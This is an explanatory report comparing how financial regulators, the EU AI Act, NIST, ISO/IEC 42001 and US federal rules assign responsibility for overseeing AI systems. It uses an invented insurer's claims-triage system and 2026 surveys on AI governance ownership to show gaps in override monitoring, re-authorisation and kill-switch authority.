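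The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. It also does not count software that follows fixed rules as a model if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it. A bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything excluded.

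These boundaries can divide a single workflow. A bank might use a statistical model to score a loan application and a generative system to summarise the applicant's documents for the loan officer. The guidance covers the score but not the summary. When the officer overrides the recommendation, the cause may be a bad score, a misleading summary or both. If model validators are responsible for the score and an AI governance team is responsible for the summary, each can conclude that the other should deal with the override. An override log would have to record which component the officer distrusted, and someone would need to own the log for the whole workflow.

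In its April bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request collects comments and does not impose rules. A Reuters report of 12 June 2026, published by CNA as *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as planned. There was no sign of its publication by late November.

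The OCC addressed the excluded systems in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November that announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence". The OCC uses that term, following a recent executive order, for the technologies people ordinarily call AI, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

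The OCC's AI supervisory framework has sixteen components and gives separate headings to human control, governance and accountability, performance monitoring, and internal audit and independent challenge (OCC, 2026). *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (law firm Greenberg Traurig, 2026) explains that the components fall under six pillars, including oversight, which covers who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. In many banks these are different people, so asking about both is a good way to find out whether the monitor's reports reach anyone accountable.

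The OCC's framework also distinguishes a person who approves an action before it happens from one who watches a system run and can intervene, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. In either case, the reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or halt what the system does. A process that amounts to clicking a button may provide no meaningful oversight. These conditions closely match those of Gaube and colleagues. An examiner could check them in addition to the reviewer's name, for instance by calculating how many approvals the reviewer gives per hour during a shift.

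How much control a bank needs depends partly on what the system can do. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The payment agent could fall outside SR 26-2 because it follows fixed rules, but still rank near the top of the November framework's risk tiers. A bank that assigns owners only from its model inventory could therefore leave the agent without an owner.

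The framework is detailed but leaves banks to decide how to assign duties. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that it creates no new requirements, attaches no fixed controls to its four illustrative risk tiers, and comes with an instruction to examiners that banks are not expected to use it for self-assessment. The firm still suggests that banks preparing for an examination identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, though a bank could organise itself differently.

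Examiners had begun asking about these matters before the framework appeared. In June, three people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, as CNA reported. The regulators also asked about human oversight and whether banks had "kill switches" that shut a system down. By October, the three agencies were also asking how banks monitored and approved the actions of AI agents, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

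Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the agencies declined to comment or did not respond. If the reports are accurate, a US bank may have to explain in an examination who can stop an AI agent, even though no published guidance directs it to appoint such a person. Only the bank and its examiner see the answers, so other banks cannot learn from them.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued broader guidance on 7 October 2026. Its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. They cover an insurer's triage system whether it uses a statistical model or a generative one, which avoids the boundary problem in the US guidance.

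Boards and senior managers should provide effective oversight of AI risks "with clear accountabilities". A firm does not need a separate AI committee if its existing structures, such as a risk committee, already provide adequate oversight and coordinate the departments involved. This suits a small insurer, where a new committee would probably have the same members as the existing ones. Coordination is the more important condition because reports tend to get lost between departments.

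Firms should apply controls such as human oversight, testing, monitoring and change management across the life cycle of an AI system, in proportion to the risk, and review them regularly. The Business Times report mentions no fixed interval for these reviews and no particular measure of human oversight. A firm could use a review to check whether anyone read the override reports, but it could also check only that the log exists.

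Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines apply from 7 October 2027, and firms have until 7 October 2028 to meet Sections 5 and 6. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a timeline by a service that tracks technology regulation, describes the first stage as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the second as covering life-cycle controls and capabilities. MAS's draft of November 2025 placed an inventory of AI uses among the risk management systems. Because human oversight is a life-cycle control, it belongs to the second stage.

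In this order, the invented insurer would have to settle who is accountable for the triage system a year before it needed override monitoring in place. That works if the accountable executive spends the year arranging the override log, the thresholds and the people to respond to them. It works less well if the insurer names someone for every system and then treats ownership as settled. The technology department might then build the override log in 2028 as its own project, with no involvement from the executive named in 2027. An inventory of AI uses rather than AI models makes this less likely, because its entries are closer to the work people do.

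MAS says a firm remains accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide as part of its services. If the firm cannot reduce the risk to a level it is willing to accept, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. This is close to the duty that nobody held at the insurer, but MAS addresses the institution and lets it choose the person responsible. The firm can suspend the supplier's system only if the contract allows it.

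The guidelines followed a consultation that ran from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a law firm's note on the draft, describes them as complementing MAS's existing principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. MAS has also published a handbook of case studies, prepared with a group of financial firms, and plans to consult again in 2027 on whether agentic AI needs further guidance. It is not obvious what should count as overriding an agent that takes hundreds of small steps, so the 2027 consultation could affect who monitors such agents and how.

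### Personal responsibility in the United Kingdom

UK regulators hold individual executives responsible under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018. A firm generally needs regulatory approval before appointing someone to a senior management function, and each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in a manager's area, the regulators can act against that manager if they did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

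The regime gives executives a strong reason to learn what happens in their area, because under a reasonable-steps test, as in Thompson's account, ignorance is a weak defence for an executive who should have expected the problem.

But a statement of responsibilities describes areas of the business, which are much larger than individual controls. The chief operating officer may be responsible for claims operations, the chief risk officer for the risk framework, and another executive for technology, and override monitoring involves all three. After something goes wrong, the regime makes it possible to identify who should have sorted this out. To prevent the problem, the executives have to agree on who receives the monthly figure and who can suspend a route, then assign those duties to named people below them.

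The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, says in its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), that banks within the statement's scope should identify a senior manager to take overall responsibility for the model risk management framework. Business units and the owners, developers and users of individual models keep their own responsibilities. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. It does not cover insurers, which are still subject to the senior managers regime.

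Under SS1/23, therefore, one executive owns the framework and other people own the individual models. The executive can require every model owner to monitor overrides and can ask why a report is missing. Whether anyone acts on a particular figure still depends on the instructions the bank writes for its model owners. The main advantage of SS1/23 over SR 26-2 is that a specific senior person has reason to worry about the quality of those instructions.

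According to Risk.net's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, consider the usual form of human oversight, in which people check individual outputs, inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before introducing the technology.

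These are officials' remarks and do not bind firms, but they address the duty missing at the insurer, which is to respond when the triage process as a whole begins to fail. A process owner would have had that duty from the start and kept it when the supplier changed the model or management raised the daily target.

Firms still need the individual checks because override monitoring depends on them. A process owner who removed the handlers' review would need another source of evidence about errors, such as a regular sample of claims that experienced staff sort without seeing the system's recommendation. The OCC's attention to the reviewer's time and authority also improves the evidence the process owner relies on.

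### Assignments compared

The table shows how much each text specifies. The final column lists the decisions a firm still has to make about re-authorisation and override monitoring.

| Text | What it assigns | To whom | What it leaves to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and OCC, SR 11-7, 2011 (replaced) | Accountability for a model's use and performance; authority to restrict use; an annual review and analysis of overrides | Model owners and risk-control staff; no specific person for the review or the analysis | Who analyses overrides, what rate is too high, and what happens if a review is late |
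| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2, 2026 | Key activities, including validation and monitoring | Individuals whom the bank identifies | Whether to monitor overrides at all, how often to review a model, and who can restrict it |
| OCC framework for examiners, 2026 | No new duties; examiners consider who monitors a system, who is accountable and whether reviewers can intervene | The bank's own choice of people | Which controls to use and who owns them |
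| Singapore's guidelines, 2026 | Oversight of AI risk from October 2027; life-cycle controls, including human oversight, by October 2028 | Boards and senior managers for oversight; the institution for the controls | Which committee to use, who operates each control, and who suspends a system |
| UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime | Responsibility for an area of the business | Individual senior managers | Which manager covers a control that crosses several areas, and to whom the work is delegated |
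| UK SS1/23, 2023 | Overall responsibility for the model risk management framework | A senior manager whom the bank identifies | Who receives and acts on the figures for a particular model |

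## What AI laws and management standards assign

Financial supervision covers only part of the economy. A hospital, employer or government department that uses AI has to look to rules written for AI in general. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, a White House memorandum for US federal agencies, and two voluntary texts, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. All four provide for organisations to assign people to oversight, but they differ in how far the assignment goes. A simple way to compare them is to ask who must notice on 1 October that the invented insurer's permission to run its triage system ended on 30 September.

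### How the EU AI Act divides oversight

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. If the insurer bought its triage software, the supplier is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. Most of the duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness.

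Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust its output, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The provider builds some of these measures into the product and can leave others to the deployer. For example, a supplier of triage software might build the screen where a handler changes a claim's route, and write in the instructions that the handler should open the claim file first.

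Article 26, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, use them to monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A deployer must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

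When overrides on the fraud route reached 19%, the insurer's procedure included no duty to suspend. The Act places that duty on the deployer as an organisation, which still has to decide which employee considers whether to suspend. The duty is hard to apply when an override report goes unread, because the company has the information but nobody there has thought about what it means.

Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system that includes an accountability framework. The framework sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for every other part of the system, including testing, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Act has no equivalent for deployers, so the insurer can comply with Article 26 without a similar document for its own departments. An insurer that built a high-risk system for its own use would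 be both provider and deployer, and would need the framework.

### Who checks the overseer

Article 26 requires named overseers but does not require any internal function to check that they are still overseeing. Its monitoring duty applies to "the operation of the high-risk AI system". When the insurer's handlers stopped opening files and the override rate fell to 1.4%, the software was still operating as its supplier intended. The insurer could claim that it had trained its handlers, given them authority and monitored the system.

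The Act can reasonably be read as requiring competence, authority and support to last, so a company that raises daily targets until handlers have no time to read the files has withdrawn the support. But the Act leaves the company to decide who checks whether this has happened. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that teams often assume an organisational chart is enough evidence of human oversight. A chart would show that the handlers report to the head of claims, but not how many minutes they have for each file or who compares their decisions with the evidence.

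The logs are of limited help because the duty covers those the system generates automatically, which may record the recommended route but not the handler's reason for changing it. The minimum retention period is also tight for a six-month review cycle. If the insurer keeps logs for exactly six months and the September review slips to November, the April records will already have been deleted.

Article 26 sets no expiry date for an ordinary high-risk system, so it does not require anyone to notice the missed date of 1 October. A provider could change this through the instructions for use, which must describe any necessary maintenance and its frequency. If the provider specified a check every six months, the insurer would have to carry it out but would still choose who did it.

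The legislators were more exact about police use of facial recognition and similar tools on recorded material. A force that uses a high-risk system to search for a particular suspect must request authorisation from a judge or comparable authority beforehand, or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, the force must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. This rule has most of the parts of a re-authorisation: a deadline, an outside decision-maker and a stated consequence.

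Under a further exception, insurers and banks that comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law are treated as having met the monitoring duty in Article 26. They must still assign overseers. A European insurer with a high-risk system would therefore follow the AI Act when assigning overseers and financial rules for much of its monitoring. Its AI governance team may read the AI Act and its risk team the financial rules, without either team connecting the two.

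### Dates and coverage after the 2026 amendment

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. They will apply to high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. The amendment did not change the wording of the duty to assign competent overseers, according to the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

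The extra time helps only if someone in each organisation is responsible for using it. An insurer that had set up a project for August 2026 may have reassigned its staff when the deadline changed.

The hypothetical triage system may also fall outside the high-risk rules. For insurance, Annex III of the Act lists systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health cover, but not systems that sort home-insurance claims. The IAPP nevertheless cites insurance claims routing as a use whose status needs more than an informal opinion, and recommends an approved note explaining why a system is or is not high-risk. That note also needs an owner, because if the insurer later used the same software to help price health policies, the original conclusion would no longer hold, and the claims department might not know that the note existed.

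### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 say about roles

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve, and a companion Playbook suggests actions for each. Unlike NIST's separate, older security framework, it has no authorising official who accepts the risk of running a system. NIST is revising the AI framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards.

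NIST's *Govern* chapter contains the main provisions on roles. One outcome is that an organisation plans its monitoring and reviews, with responsibilities "clearly defined, including determining the frequency of periodic review". Another is that policies "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for overseeing AI systems. The accompanying notes recommend distinguishing people who oversee a system from people who only use it. The insurer would need to make this distinction between its handlers and whoever reads the override report.

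The Playbook also comes closer than the AI Act to providing a check on the overseer. It suggests that organisations identify who is responsible for evaluating whether risk management processes work and for making corrections based on the results. An insurer that followed this suggestion would know whom to ask why the 1.4% figure had led to no action.

NIST's framework partly addresses the September deadline. An organisation that followed it would have set a review frequency and defined the related roles, but the framework does not specify what happens when a review is late. NIST does warn that abruptly ending the use of a system can increase risk, and it recommends planning for business continuity and for other systems that depend on it. The warning is relevant to any permission that expires automatically, especially if it expires during a backlog like the insurer's.

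ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. Unlike the NIST framework, it lets an organisation seek independent certification. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles. These must include responsibility for making sure that the management system conforms to the standard and for reporting to top management on its performance.

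Under a control in Annex A, the organisation should also define and allocate AI roles according to its needs. Organisations can exclude Annex A controls if they justify the exclusion. The guidance in Annex B covers human oversight more directly, with the example of reviewers who check a system's outputs and have the authority to override them. Clause 9 requires internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals, so a certified insurer would eventually have a chance to discover the missed date. If the audit took place in March, the triage system might have run for five months without permission.

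An auditor could base requests for evidence on both texts. NIST provides some of the questions, such as who will receive a concern that an AI system no longer meets the organisation's ethical framework, followed by "Do they have authority to modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI?" The table applies this approach to the insurer.

| Provision | Evidence an auditor could request | Problem it could reveal |
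|---|---|---|
| NIST, frequency of periodic review | The dates on which reviews were due and took place, with the person responsible for each | A review that nobody carried out or chased |
| NIST, separate roles for overseers and users | Written duties and training records for the handlers and for the reader of the override report | Handlers who are expected to monitor themselves |
| NIST, authority to limit or stop use | A demonstration in which the named person suspends a route in a test version of the system | A recipient of reports who cannot act on them |
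| ISO/IEC 42001, assignment and communication of roles | The written assignment, and an interview with the person it names | An owner who does not know about the duty |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management review | Minutes that record the override figures and the decision that followed | Reports that managers received but did not use |

Documents alone would be enough to pass a weak audit on most rows. The interview and the demonstration are more informative because they are harder to prepare from a template.

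### Who holds the duties in US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies are run, sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. A federal agency that used the insurer's triage system for disaster-relief claims would probably have to meet them, because OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for deciding requests for critical benefits or detecting fraud against government services.

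OMB divides the work among several officials. The agency head appoints a Chief AI Officer, who sets up processes for monitoring high-impact systems, keeps a central record of them and oversees compliance. A programme official accepts the risk of a particular use and signs the impact assessment. OMB wants that official to be at the "lowest appropriate level" and preferably accountable for the programme's outcome. Before the official signs, an agency reviewer who did not work on the system comments on the assessment. The larger agencies also need an AI governance board chaired at deputy secretary level.

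This arrangement would suit the claims example well because the official who signs for the risk also runs the programme, and so has a reason to care whether handlers are reading the files. OMB also requires agencies to provide "training, assessment, and oversight" for the people who interpret and act on the output, which amounts to a duty to check the overseers. It does not specify who performs the check or mention override rates.

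Every impact assessment must include a schedule for reassessing the system, but OMB sets no interval and does not say who must track the schedule. An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply with the minimum practices, and a missed reassessment could reasonably count as non-compliance. The Chief AI Officer oversees compliance, so is most likely responsible for catching missed reassessments. An agency would do well to put this responsibility in writing, because the programme official who signed the assessment could just as easily be expected to track the schedule.

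OMB assigns responsibility for waivers much more clearly than responsibility for ordinary permission to operate. A Chief AI Officer may waive a minimum practice for a specific use after finding in writing that complying would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and may not delegate this responsibility to a lower-ranking official. OMB must be notified within 30 days when an officer grants or revokes a waiver, and the agency must publish a summary. OMB does not say that a waiver lapses if nobody certifies it.

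One difficulty is that the same officer promotes AI use, oversees compliance and grants exceptions. Agencies set different limits on these exceptions. The National Archives allows its Chief AI Officer to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a recently revised Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive lets its officer waive any of the department's own AI requirements, including prohibitions, as long as the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

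That revision, reported in October 2026, takes its definition of high-impact AI from M-25-21, which is good evidence that the memorandum is still in force. The executive order of 29 September that brought "super intelligence" into official use did not require agencies to reissue older documents, as National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* explains.

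The memorandum gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact systems or stop using them. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* describes an inquiry to 28 agencies. Several had complied, including NASA and the Department of Labor. Others had reclassified some uses or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. These findings do not establish that those few kept running systems they should have stopped, but they suggest that the requirement to stop using noncompliant systems needs someone to enforce it.

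### When human review changes the classification

Reclassifying an AI use can be legitimate, but it can also remove the monitoring that would show whether the new classification is right. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, issued advice on using AI in hiring. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally does not regard an AI summary of a job application as high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If officials simply approve the output, their agency must treat the use as high-impact.

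OPM's distinction is sound, but review can deteriorate, as it did at the insurer. Suppose an agency documents in January that its officials read every application, but by June they have begun to accept the summaries instead. The use is now high-impact, but the agency is not applying the monitoring OMB requires for such uses because it still classifies the system as not high-impact. OMB lets the Chief AI Officer revisit a classification at any time, but the officer needs a reason to do so. Checking a small sample of decisions against the original applications each quarter would provide that reason.

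### The case for leaving the structure open

The drafters had good reasons not to prescribe departments. Article 26 of the EU AI Act preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it implements the provider's oversight measures. A clinic with twelve staff and a bank with fifty thousand may use the same system, but the clinic cannot staff separate risk, AI governance and audit functions. NIST likewise considers the three lines model potentially impractical for smaller organisations, and it describes its Playbook as voluntary and not a checklist. OMB instead wants to reduce bureaucratic bottlenecks, so it allows agencies to use existing boards and to place decisions with officials close to the work.

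Detailed structures can also become outdated. A law that assigned override monitoring to the model validation team would be useless to an organisation without one, and would fit poorly if a supplier did the validation. It might also encourage a company to create the required post and give it to someone with no time for the work.

These arguments count against telling an organisation which team should do a task, but much less against requiring it to name someone for each task. The clinic could name its practice manager to receive the monitoring results and its senior doctor to suspend the system, without creating a department. A short rule can assign a recurring decision to one official and forbid that official to delegate it, as OMB's waiver rule does. A similar sentence for ordinary permissions would identify who must check the date on 1 October, and a second could say whether the system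 stops if that person forgets.

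## What surveys and interviews report about ownership

An organisation can name these people without waiting for a rule. Surveys from 2026 give some idea of how far organisations have got. Most large companies have made someone responsible at board level, but responsibility is less settled below the board. Nearly all the surveys cover AI governance or AI risk as a whole, and none of the published results show how many organisations have a named owner for a particular oversight control, such as override monitoring. Several survey sponsors sell software, advice or recruitment to companies worried about AI governance, so they have a reason to emphasise problems.

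### Divided accountability in banks

There is more evidence about banks than about other industries because trade publications and professional associations regularly compare banks' risk practices. Risk.net's 2026 operational risk study covered 61 banks. *Operational Risk*, Risk.net's collection of articles on the subject, reports that accountability for AI risk was fragmented and that most banks did not have enough controls to contain it. Only subscribers can see the full results. The public summaries give no percentage for either finding and do not define "fragmented". The word could describe a bank where five executives each own a clear part of AI risk, or a bank with an ownership gap, where nobody is sure who owns it.

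The study also found that 81% of banks used AI to support at least one area of operational risk. Adoption was highest in information security, where 28% had AI in production and 43% were running pilots or using it in limited cases. This complicates ownership: an operational risk team that uses AI in its own work acts as the business unit for that system, so someone outside the team has to challenge how the team uses it.

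Bankers disagree about who should manage AI risk. Risk.net's *Banks split over AI risk management* reports that some treat it as a model risk for specialist teams, while others want senior leaders to oversee it as an enterprise-wide risk. Lloyds Banking Group has made its model risk office accountable for the roll-out of AI, according to *Lloyds draws a (second) line on AI risk*. But *Risk Live* reports that model managers at a Risk.net conference expected the first line to take charge of testing AI models. A bank could do both if it writes down which tests the first line runs and who can reject the results.

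Risk.net also studied model risk management at 44 banks in 2026. According to the public summaries in *Model Risk*, most had set up AI governance committees, but ownership was again fragmented. Banks were building governance for generative AI in parallel with model risk management, so two teams could each oversee part of the same workflow, as they can under the 2026 US guidance.

The model risk study also offers some support for the idea that ownership weakens after launch. Many banks did not document what to do if a Tier 1 model (one the bank ranks as most important) failed. Validation before deployment was strong, but escalation of breaches afterwards was ad hoc, even at some large lenders. If nobody has decided in advance who should be told about a breach, nobody clearly owns the task of receiving reports. However, the finding covers models in general, not only AI, and the public summary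 does not give a number for "many".

ORX, an association of financial firms that share information about operational risk, published a report in June 2026 on generative AI, including AI agents. ORX (2026) surveyed more than 30 financial institutions and held discussions with 160 risk professionals from 66 firms. It offers the report as a way to identify gaps in governance, accountability, risk appetite and metrics. Only ORX members and subscribers to its cyber service can read the findings. The public description shows that firms are discussing accountability, but not how many have a problem with it.

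ProSight Financial Association, a bankers' association, and the consultancy Oliver Wyman surveyed more than 140 chief risk officers and people in equivalent roles in North America. Only 12% described their AI governance and approvals framework as "highly developed", according to ProSight's *AI in Risk Management*. The figure was 17% at larger banks and 10% at banks with less than $50 billion in assets. Another 26% said their AI risk frameworks were too immature to support wider use. The other 88% do not necessarily have weak approvals, because a framework can be good enough without being highly developed. Oliver Wyman advises banks on risk and may benefit if they decide that their frameworks need work.

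### Whether banks check their human reviewers

The model risk study included a much more specific question about how banks know whether one control, human review of generative AI, works. Only one in five used tools to monitor this formally, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. WatersTechnology has the same publisher as Risk.net and also limits the full article to subscribers.

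Six global systemically important banks, whose failure could endanger the wider financial system, answered this question. Four of them and two challenger banks, which are newer competitors to the established lenders, used performance indicators such as hit rates, escalations and error detection. Other banks relied on judgement. Six banks would be 14% of the 44 in the study, but one in five of 30. Perhaps some banks skipped the question, or others used different kinds of tools. It is unclear from the public text which explanation is correct.

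A check that relies on judgement can still be serious. At the invented insurer, an experienced manager who reads 20 claim files a week may learn more about the handlers' work than an analyst who only watches the override rate. But the check may end when that manager changes jobs, and internal audit will struggle to test it if the manager keeps no record. Performance indicators solve those two problems, but they may not measure the quality of review well. They also need an owner, and the public results do not identify who receives the indicators at the six banks or what that person must do when one gets worse.

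The records behind human review were incomplete too. A third of the banks kept no logs for their generative AI models, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. Roughly half kept logs but used them mainly for audits or for investigations after something went wrong. Only one, a specialist European lender, kept and reviewed a complete record of prompts and outputs from its models in production.

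These logs record the model's inputs and outputs rather than staff overrides, but an analyst who wants to know why a loan officer rejected a summary needs to see the summary. If a bank keeps logs mainly as evidence for later investigations, it can have complete records of a fault that nobody has noticed, as the insurer did with its unread override report.

### The claim that 72% of banks lack kill switches

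A widely repeated figure suggests that most US banks could not stop a failing AI model. It comes from the *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks. The index is based on an April 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals. The respondents were fairly senior, with 30% being directors or senior directors and another 31% executives or vice-presidents.

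The question was, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Of the respondents, 37.83% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34.35% chose kill-switch protocols, which together make the 72%. The rest chose customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks. The percentages correspond to 87, 79, 28 and 36 people, which add up to exactly 230, so each respondent evidently gave one answer.

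Answers to this kind of question rank a bank's weaknesses but don't measure how serious each one is. Suppose one bank tests its kill switch every month but handles the other three areas even better. Its risk manager would truthfully name kill switches as the least prepared area. A second bank has no kill switch but is even less prepared for regulatory reporting, so its risk manager would name reporting. The kill-switch figure would therefore include the first bank but not the second.

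The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34.35% in its 28 May announcement as respondents saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Its web page promoting the index referred to "over 70 percent of institutions" instead of respondents, although several of the 230 respondents could work for the same bank. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, went further, though the article describes the question correctly. Corporate Compliance Insights also reported the result accurately, as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared.

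Seventy-nine of 230 bankers considered kill switches the weakest part of their bank's response to AI incidents. Nobody can use that figure to estimate how many banks have a kill switch, or how many have named a person to use it.

Sumeet Chabria, who runs the consultancy Thoughtlinks, told American Banker that a bank needs a rehearsed plan for its kill switch that covers who has the authority to use it, what triggers it, what the fallback is, and who notifies the regulator and the customer. He does not count a kill switch as a control unless the bank has tested it in production. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC who now runs a technology consultancy, told the publication he thought most institutions using AI had not defined the abnormal behaviour that should make someone stop it. He also warned that switching off a system during payments or fraud screening, with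 no fallback, is itself an operational incident. He prefers graduated steps that slow the system down, restrict it or bring in human approval before a full stop. Suspending only the fraud route at the insurer would be one such step. Both men sell advice on technology, but their points are sensible.

Wolters Kluwer also asked which human factor posed the greatest risk to respondents' AI safety frameworks. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system's output, came first with 34.21%, and misaligned incentives came second with 27.19%. These results fit the earlier explanation that speed targets discourage proper review, but they are opinions about risk, not records of how reviewers behaved.

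One heading in the index, "Fairness risk does not have a clear owner", has little evidence behind it. Wolters Kluwer asked which predictive AI capability introduced the most significant governance and fairness risk, and 43.91% of respondents answered that all predictive models did so equally. It did not ask them who owned that risk. A bank could have a clear owner for fairness risk and still think that all its models raise the same concern.

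### Which executive owns AI governance

Outside finance, the clearest figures on ownership come from IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, an executive search firm. They surveyed 514 chief information security officers about who had primary accountability for AI governance at their company. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that between 15% and 19%, depending on company size, said no single executive had it. The most common owner also varied with company size.

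| Company revenue | Security chiefs who answered | Most common owner | Chief information officer | Chief information security officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | Chief information security officer | 20% | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | Chief information officer | 38% | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) | 18% | 7% |

The ranking in the bottom row is uncertain. With 73 respondents, 22% is about 16 people and 18% is about 13, so a few different answers would have put the chief information officer first. The larger pattern, that security chiefs are much less likely to own AI governance at big companies, is more reliable. This is probably because those companies can afford to appoint someone else.

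The proportion without a single accountable executive hardly changed with company size. If owners were missing mainly because more people share the work, one might expect the largest companies to lack one more often. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, because size was measured by revenue, which is a poor guide to how many teams share a control, and large companies can also afford more people to coordinate those teams.

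All the answers came from security chiefs. A security chief may not know that the chief risk officer has accepted responsibility for AI, or may consider the arrangement too vague to count. Asking the chief risk officers at the same companies would help check this. Some of the companies without a single accountable executive may also have given the work to a committee. The answers therefore show that some security chiefs see no clear owner at executive level, but not that the individual controls have no owners.

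The sponsors also found rapid growth in the role of head of AI security. At companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, 65% had assigned the role, 18% as a dedicated job and 47% in combination with another leadership role. Artico recruits security executives, so it may benefit from companies creating such posts. Appointing a head of AI security could also blur ownership. That person would naturally deal with an attack on the triage system, but colleagues might assume that they also watch for handlers who approve everything.

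### Board responsibility and harm from AI agents

IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* reports much clearer ownership at the top of large organisations. The research company Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM between 14 and 24 September 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Some 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, including 26% whose organisation had a dedicated board committee.

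IBM contrasts this with the answers about harm from AI agents. Respondents most often named the chief information officer or chief technology officer as responsible for adverse outcomes, but only 17% chose that answer. IBM concludes that there is no clear consensus on accountability.

That is true across companies, but it does not mean that 83% of them have no owner. Suppose six companies each named one person to answer for harm from agents, and each chose someone in a different role, such as technology chief, chief risk officer or head of operations. Each role would account for only 17% of answers, even though every company had a clear owner. IBM's announcement does not identify ownership gaps because it does not report how many executives said that nobody was responsible, or how many gave a different answer from a colleague at the same company.

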